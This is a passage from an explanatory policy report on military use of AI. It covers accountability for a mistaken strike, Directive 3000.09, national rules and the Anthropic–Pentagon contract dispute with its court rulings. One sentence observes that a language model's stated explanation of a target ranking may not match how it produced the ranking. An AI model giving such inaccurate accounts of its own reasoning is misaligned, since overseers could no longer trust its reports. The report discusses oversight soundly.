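Some philosophers deny it, because people chose to build, buy and use the machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's article, rejects his argument and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. On this view, a machine is responsible for its decisions if it genuinely makes them, and otherwise the people behind it are responsible. This rightly rules out blaming the language model for the school. But it does not follow that any of those people did something bad enough to deserve punishment, because a disaster can result from several small and forgivable mistakes.

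In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the machine's actions in advance. Consent removes some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow. Such consent could justify a forced resignation, but hardly a prison sentence for a mistake the person could not have prevented.

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, argues that soldiers without AI also make innocent mistakes for which nobody goes to prison, so a gap in responsibility matters only if AI widens it. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable either, and that nobody can cleanly compare human and machine errors when people and software produce them together. Heller is right that a tired analyst could have missed the same note. But a fault in a widely used model can affect hundreds of files at once, so a state has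 more reason to look for it and less excuse if it fails to find it.

A more practical reply is that existing law suffices if courts adapt and enforce it. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would answer for it, and developers and procurement officials could too. People who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely could be liable as accessories. This would cover the commander who ignored three warnings. But judges would have to accept a program's output in place of a subordinate's crime, and defendants would point out that the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

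### Paying without proving fault

In 2016, Crootof proposed holding states liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war, instead of looking for a criminal. The state would have to pay for these violations, as a company pays for the damage its products cause. For autonomous weapons, it would be liable even if it had taken every precaution. Victims would not have to trace the error, and states would have a reason to use these weapons more carefully and less often.

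That version might not cover the strike on the school, because a person approved it. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), a later article with the same short title, goes much further. It would make states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts, whatever the weapon.

Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate* that liability without fault is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. A rich state might also treat dead civilians as an affordable expense. The largest obstacle is getting states to consent to a court's jurisdiction. When Crootof first wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, and the United States, China, Russia and France were not among them. But states sometimes pay voluntarily, as the United States did when it gave about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early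 2007.

Sparrow thinks relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why, so money would meet only part of his demand. Establishing responsibility and the reasons for the deaths requires evidence, and different claims about the school strike require different records.

| Claim | Records needed |
|---|---|
| The officer knew about the school | The officer's question to the model, and a log of the documents the officer opened |
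| The commander ignored warnings | Dated complaints about the model, proof that the commander received them, and the summary as the commander saw it |
| The official fielded the model carelessly | Test results, the weapon review, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk |
| The company is liable | The contract's specifications, the company's warnings and internal fault reports, and the exact model version |
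| The state neglected precautions | The required checks, the time available, and the other intelligence within reach |
| The state owes compensation regardless of fault | Proof of whose missile hit the school, and of who died or was injured |

The armed force or its supplier would hold most of these records, though pending US legislation would require some record-keeping. If compensation were paid regardless of fault, outsiders could often gather the evidence themselves from missile fragments, satellite images and hospital lists.

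## Which national rules bind armed forces that use AI?

Most American rules on military AI are internal Pentagon policy, which the defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The best known is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012, long before anyone used a language model to prepare a strike, and last revised it in January 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

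The current text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator sends it after one launcher in a photograph, and autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any launcher of that type. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 revision.

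Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, a process known as the senior review.

| Use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A language model summarises reports on launchers | Not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |
| A missile strikes the one launcher an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A warship's guns shoot down a salvo of missiles while an operator watches | Autonomous, under supervision | No, because they defend a crewed ship against objects |
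| A loitering munition hunts for any launcher of one type | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. At each stage, the officials check that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force, that the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon must also finish its attack within a set time and area. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions from its operator.

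The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre points out that, since 2023, a waiver has required a request from only one of the reviewing officials. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive does not specify how large the change must be, so officials would have to decide whether a new version of an AI model requires a new review.

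The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has not changed since 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted in 2022 that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive's wording is deliberately vague because a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile needs a different rule from a staff choosing buildings to bomb. But the vagueness also makes a violation hard to prove. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons.

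In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The directive requires less than that, so the department could abandon the practice without breaking its own rule.

### Why planning models usually fall outside it

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". A language model that summarises intelligence or drafts plans normally belongs to the last group.

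Maven is a harder case because its users can order strikes from it. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out or prioritise targets, as long as an operator selects the targets. A lawyer could argue that targeting software connected to a launcher is part of such a weapon. If so, the directive's testing rules would apply to Maven, but it still would not need the senior review.

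CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then apply closer to where many errors begin. The proposal would also need a clear threshold, because Maven does logistics as well as targeting, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot review every update to it.

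The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also weak for drones. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them, according to a July 2026 article in Just Security. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, which can change faster than the hardware.

### An overdue revision

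In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

Trump's memorandum gives few details of what the new directive should contain. It requires the directive to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster adoption, but does not mention whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

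In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, NDTV reported. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says US forces may need completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for ethical guidelines, but contains no such guidelines. The doctrine is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year review and included more on reducing civilian harm.

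### The 2020 principles and the 2024 prohibitions

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, including software that is not a weapon. Staff must remain responsible for the AI (responsible), limit unintended bias (equitable), understand how it works (traceable), test it for well-defined uses (reliable) and be able to switch it off (governable).

The department does not appear to have revoked the principles, and the 2023 directive still requires AI in weapons to comply with them. But their influence has probably declined. In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" in terms of models without ideological "tuning" or limits on lawful military use. The Arms Control Association read the memo as implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints. In his June memorandum, Trump asks for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable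 and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. These requirements cover much of "responsible", "reliable" and "governable". The memorandum has no clear equivalent of "traceable", the principle that would matter most after a mistaken strike, and it replaces the concern about unintended bias with a ban on embedding "ideological bias".

In October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25. His administration published a framework with it that barred national-security agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it had been rigorously tested and trained staff remained responsible for the estimates. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical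 to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Another clause banned intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a warning. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo seems to be what this clause was meant to prevent, if CNN's sources described it correctly. The ban was apparently still in force that spring, so either nobody enforced it or the analyst did not know about it.

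Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its associated guidance. The new memorandum prohibits using AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", though such surveillance was by definition already forbidden. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum does order a new governance policy for AI in national-security systems and a classified annex. Either could contain more specific limits, but the public will not be able to read the annex.

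### What Congress has passed and what it has only drafted

Existing statutes mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires the Pentagon to report yearly on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed in December 2025, also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers from the senior review and to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. None of these acts sets general limits on using a language model to prepare strikes.

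The fiscal 2027 bill could go further, but Congress had not completed it as of the first week of December 2026, so its provisions described below are still proposals.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version in June. The committee repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to make it more specific, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, receive enough data to monitor them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something fails. The systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would write the senior review into law, set testing criteria, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

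Records of "logic" are easier to keep for some software than for others. A program that ranks missiles by distance and fuel can store its calculation, but a language model's written explanation of its ranking may not reflect how the model produced it.

The Senate text would also ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would prohibit. The Senate text is narrower than the 2024 framework because, like the promise made in Lima, it does not clearly cover systems that warn of an attack.

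The proposed ban described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) would make it illegal to use AI for lethal force without appropriate human judgement, or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers the surveillance provisions less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, and notes that the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

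Much of the wording comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which focuses on human judgement in autonomous weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well.

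O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's order to rewrite the directive, because it would keep humans from being removed from the "kill chain". This may overstate the provision's effect. It would stop the Pentagon from dropping the existing standard, but that standard has never required a person to approve every strike.

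The House version covers decision support more fully. An amendment would require the Pentagon to write a policy on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including software for planning, target development and matching weapons to targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. A language model that summarises a target file would fit that description much better than it fits Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon could write a weak policy. The House bill also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

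The two approaches could be combined, with the Senate's duties to keep records and allow intervention applied to the House's wider range of software.

The House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. A Senate motion to begin debate had failed on 14 July, when 50 senators voted for it and 46 against. It needed 60 votes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes the Democrats' opposition to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not to the AI provisions. If the two chambers do not agree on a text before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, both bills will lapse.

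### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act is binding and backed by fines, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act's drafters reasoned that defence is mainly a matter for member states and that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force.

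The act therefore does not apply when an army uses a civilian model for military purposes, such as ranking targets. If a French company sells the same model to banks and to the army, it must still meet its duties for the commercial product, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and the army may benefit from that work. The exclusion ends when a military system moves to civilian use. If the police borrow the army's software to watch a demonstration, the act applies, and the police must make sure that the software complies.

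The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. Intelligence and other national-security work is exempt only if states still respect human rights and democratic institutions. The boundary between defence and national-security work could matter for a model that analyses intercepted phone calls for both an army and a domestic security service.

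Britain has no statute on military AI, but its internal rules cover more than the American directive. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence, including planning models. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for applying the rules. The standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Wider ministry policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The British position is close to the American one, because in both countries the defence ministry decides what is appropriate.

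China does not appear to have published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, it called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, that is stricter than the American directive, but it is a diplomatic position, and outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese commanders have matching orders. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that the army runs only for its own staff, much as in Europe.

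### Should the rules be law?

Internal policy can be detailed and can change quickly. New Pentagon rules on AI-assisted programming took effect on 8 September 2026, eight days after they were approved. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a person approve changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used. The department has published no equally specific rule for AI-generated summaries of target files, although a similar rule would not be hard to write.

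The same flexibility makes policy easy to abolish. Biden's prohibitions lasted less than 20 months. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, said in June that he understood why the military wanted to be left alone but no longer thought policy was enough. Scharre also wants legislation, but only a general framework that leaves the Pentagon room to adapt.

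His caution is reasonable. Definitions in this field go out of date quickly, and Congress may be slow to correct them, since it has not passed even its annual defence bill on time this year. A requirement that operators can always intervene might rule out a drone designed to keep working after the enemy has jammed its radio link, unless lawmakers accept limits set before launch as a form of control. Delays in fielding weapons can also kill people. In September Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting for counter-drone equipment against the risk of using it, and said legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

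This argument is weaker against most of the Senate text. The Pentagon already has to carry out the senior review, so writing it into law would add little delay. Logs and incident reports take some money and computing power, but they need not delay an urgent strike. It would be better for Congress to require testing, record-keeping and failure reports, and for the Pentagon to set and update the technical thresholds. Congress could also keep a waiver for emergencies, as long as it learns of each use.

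According to War on the Rocks, however, the administration has rejected or refused to follow some requirements of the fiscal 2026 defence act. Congress then has to enforce them through its control of funding, hearings or, in the extreme case, impeachment. These remedies are slow and political, so they are poorly suited to problems such as a missing test report.

### Who can check from outside

Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon applies even its public rules. In 2023 officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The testing office, DOT&E, can see secret results but is part of the department, and Hegseth has cut its staff. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and can audit AI programmes, though it depends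 on the department for access and can only recommend changes.

Courts do little to enforce these rules. Trump's memorandum expressly creates no right to sue over a breach, and a civilian abroad would rarely know that a strike had involved a model. In Europe, the authorities that enforce the AI Act have no power over purely military systems.

That leaves the defence committees as the main outside check in the United States. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House's incident programme was an attempt to make the Pentagon report things "it doesn't want to have a lot of oversight over". The programme's value would depend on who decides what counts as an incident. If the unit that used the model decides alone, it may record a mistaken strike as a database error without mentioning the AI. An inspector with a security clearance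 and access to the logs could challenge that account. The Pentagon could also publish yearly totals of reviews, waivers and incidents without revealing how any weapon works.

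## May a company restrict how an armed force uses its model?

Congress has set few binding limits on military AI, so some of the firmest limits on the Pentagon's use of a language model came from a supplier's contract. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to put the model to "any lawful use". Their dispute led to two federal rulings, four weeks apart, with opposite results.

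### How a contract term led to a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin in one of Anthropic's two cases. The order describes a military version of the usage policy that was looser than the public one and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says the policy also allowed weapons development. The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. According to the order, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records from that time contain no supply-chain concern about the company.

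In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in the department's AI contracts.

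The Pentagon also came to doubt that it could rely on Anthropic. Michael says the company's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court identify the operation as the raid on Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

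Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it did not, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second implies that the government cannot do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

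At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

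The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo from Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so the company had to bring two cases.

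| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
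| Position since then | An injunction blocks it | It remains in force |

Lin read Section 3252 as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but not a company's open insistence on a contract term. The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but Lin found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. She wrote that the statute would hardly restrict the secretary if asking difficult questions made a supplier an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. For instance, he told Congress that no milder measure was available but did not discuss any.

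She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited Hegseth's accusations of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and a memo in which Michael gave the company's statements to the press as a reason for raising its risk level. The government had also kept negotiating with the company it portrayed as a saboteur, and later discussed working with it on its new model, Mythos. Finally, Lin found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier.

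Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" requires a bad motive, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously". According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that the act covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how the product functions. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but considered them irrelevant.

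The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company's views on AI regulation played no part. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the judges excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days.

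The two rulings can coexist because they interpret different statutes. One covers "any person" who manipulates a product, while the other covers "an adversary" who subverts it, so a company can fall under the first without falling under the second. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The practical effects also differ. Contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, but they may use it for other work, such as a boot maker's advertisements, and other federal agencies may use it too.

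The courts are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin judged more acts, including Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings, which explains part of the difference. But both courts considered Michael's reasons for the designation. Lin concluded that officials were punishing criticism, whereas Katsas and Rao saw a failed contract negotiation.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is possible but very broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reading would seem to cover every commercial model. The secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the court readily accepted Hegseth's findings on both points. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now be a supply-chain risk too.

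### Judge Henderson's dissent and the next step

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within it, but the word "not" must be missing, because otherwise she would have agreed with the majority. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In April, all three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

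On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. The government had also appealed against Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

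The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says contractors should treat the designation as binding until it is overturned. The Pentagon says it has already stopped using Claude.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI published parts of its agreement on 28 February, the day after announcing it. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the company said it had kept limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of its safety filters, and staff with security clearances stay involved. After criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that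 uses personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

Google has published less. The technology news site The Information reported in April that the company had agreed to let its model be used for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. Under the reported contract, the model "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. A Google spokesperson repeated the principle about human oversight. According to Axios, Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February. xAI does not appear to have published specific limits for its military work.

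| Company | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful |
| OpenAI | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google, as reported | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
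| xAI | No specific limit published | No specific limit published |

OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is close to what Anthropic wanted, although it applies only to "intentional" surveillance. OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker. Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause would allow some weapons that Anthropic's terms ruled out. But keeping the models in the cloud makes it harder to put one inside a drone that has to work without a connection.

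If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, OpenAI's safety filters would seem to count as well. The difference is that the Pentagon agreed to the filters, though it could withdraw its agreement.

### Protests by employees

Staff at these companies have protested against military contracts, with mixed results. In April 2025 two Microsoft engineers interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary event over its work for the Israeli military, and both soon lost their jobs. In August protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The following month the company disabled some services for an Israeli defence unit. By then newspapers had also exposed the unit's archive of phone calls, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed.

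In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Some also supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March and said the company should have spent longer considering surveillance and autonomous weapons. In April about 600 Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google went ahead with its agreement. In 2018 a staff protest had been enough to end Google's part in Project Maven. One reason for the change may be that a company that refuses can now expect a competitor to replace it within hours, as OpenAI replaced Anthropic.

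### What a promise to obey the law adds

Anthropic was worried about mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in such surveillance, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If it is already illegal, a contract clause against it would not restrict the department any further. However, the two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", which would matter for purchased data.

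In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar histories collected from apps. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and did not think the ruling required a warrant to do so. It said it had given staff permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of the data.

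Suppose an analyst has a purchased file of the movements of a million American phones, and asks a model which owners attended a protest and where they sleep. A person might need hours to trace one owner, but a model connected to the right databases could trace thousands overnight. If government lawyers consider the purchase and the search lawful, a clause that forbids only unlawful surveillance would not prevent the search. Anthropic's limit would prevent it, as would OpenAI's amended clause if the surveillance is intentional.

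Purchased data seems to have been important in the final negotiations. In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". This is only Anthropic's side, but it would explain why the talks failed over something the Pentagon said it did not want to do.

A promise to obey current law can still have some value. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so the old limits would still apply if the government relaxed those rules. A contract also gives the company its own right to object. Citizens often cannot challenge secret surveillance in court because they cannot prove that it affected them. A group of lawyers, journalists and activists lost a Supreme Court case in 2013 for this reason. A company would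 only have to prove that the customer had broken the contract, though it would first need to find out about the breach.

### The Pentagon's case

The strongest argument for "any lawful use" is that voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier that takes on essential military work and then keeps control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise held that balancing the risks of new technology is the job of the president and the defence secretary.

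A supplier's veto could also lead to deaths. Suppose drones are approaching a base from all directions, and the only way to stop them in time is to let software assign the interceptors without waiting for a person. The commander would not have time to ask the supplier for an exception. Even when no exception is needed, soldiers may hesitate to rely on a system if they do not know which orders it will refuse.

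However, the evidence does not support the most alarming version of this argument, Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government dropped that claim, and Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot do this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Judges Katsas and Rao gave the concern more weight. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), they suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier could be reason enough.

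A limit written into a contract is also easier to plan around than an unexpected one. The department knew that it could not use Claude for autonomous warfare, so it could have chosen another system to defend the base. That was harder in February, before the Pentagon had cleared Claude's competitors for classified work.

The Pentagon therefore has a good case for ending its contract with a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic accepted this and repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon also has some reason to keep Claude out of contractors' military software, where its presence might go unnoticed. Neither reason justifies barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic.

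### The company's case

Anthropic's argument from technical knowledge works better for weapons than for surveillance. The company has tested Claude extensively and knows many of the ways it fails. Language models are known to make errors and behave inconsistently, so they are poorly suited to choosing whom to kill without supervision. If tests show that a model can do this reliably, the argument will no longer hold. Amodei has acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

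Better technology would not make mass surveillance more acceptable, because a model that identified every protester correctly would be more dangerous to a democracy than one that made frequent mistakes. Anthropic also worries that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection is political. The company is entitled to that objection, but its engineers have no special authority on the question, and the Pentagon can reasonably reply that it did not ask for the company's political opinion.

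The simplest defence of such restrictions is that a business may decline to sell something. A locksmith can install a lock for the police but refuse to open a neighbour's door for them, even if they have a warrant, and the police will find another locksmith. Anthropic went further than refusing to sell, because it wanted to keep supplying Claude while excluding certain uses. But the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted those terms, and commercial software licences often contain similar restrictions.

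Refusal can be expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's actions, if they took full effect, could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller company might give in to the same threat. Companies also change their minds without government pressure. OpenAI, Meta and Google have all relaxed their military restrictions since 2024, so the public can rely on such limits only as long as a company finds them worth keeping.

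### Could a company detect a breach?

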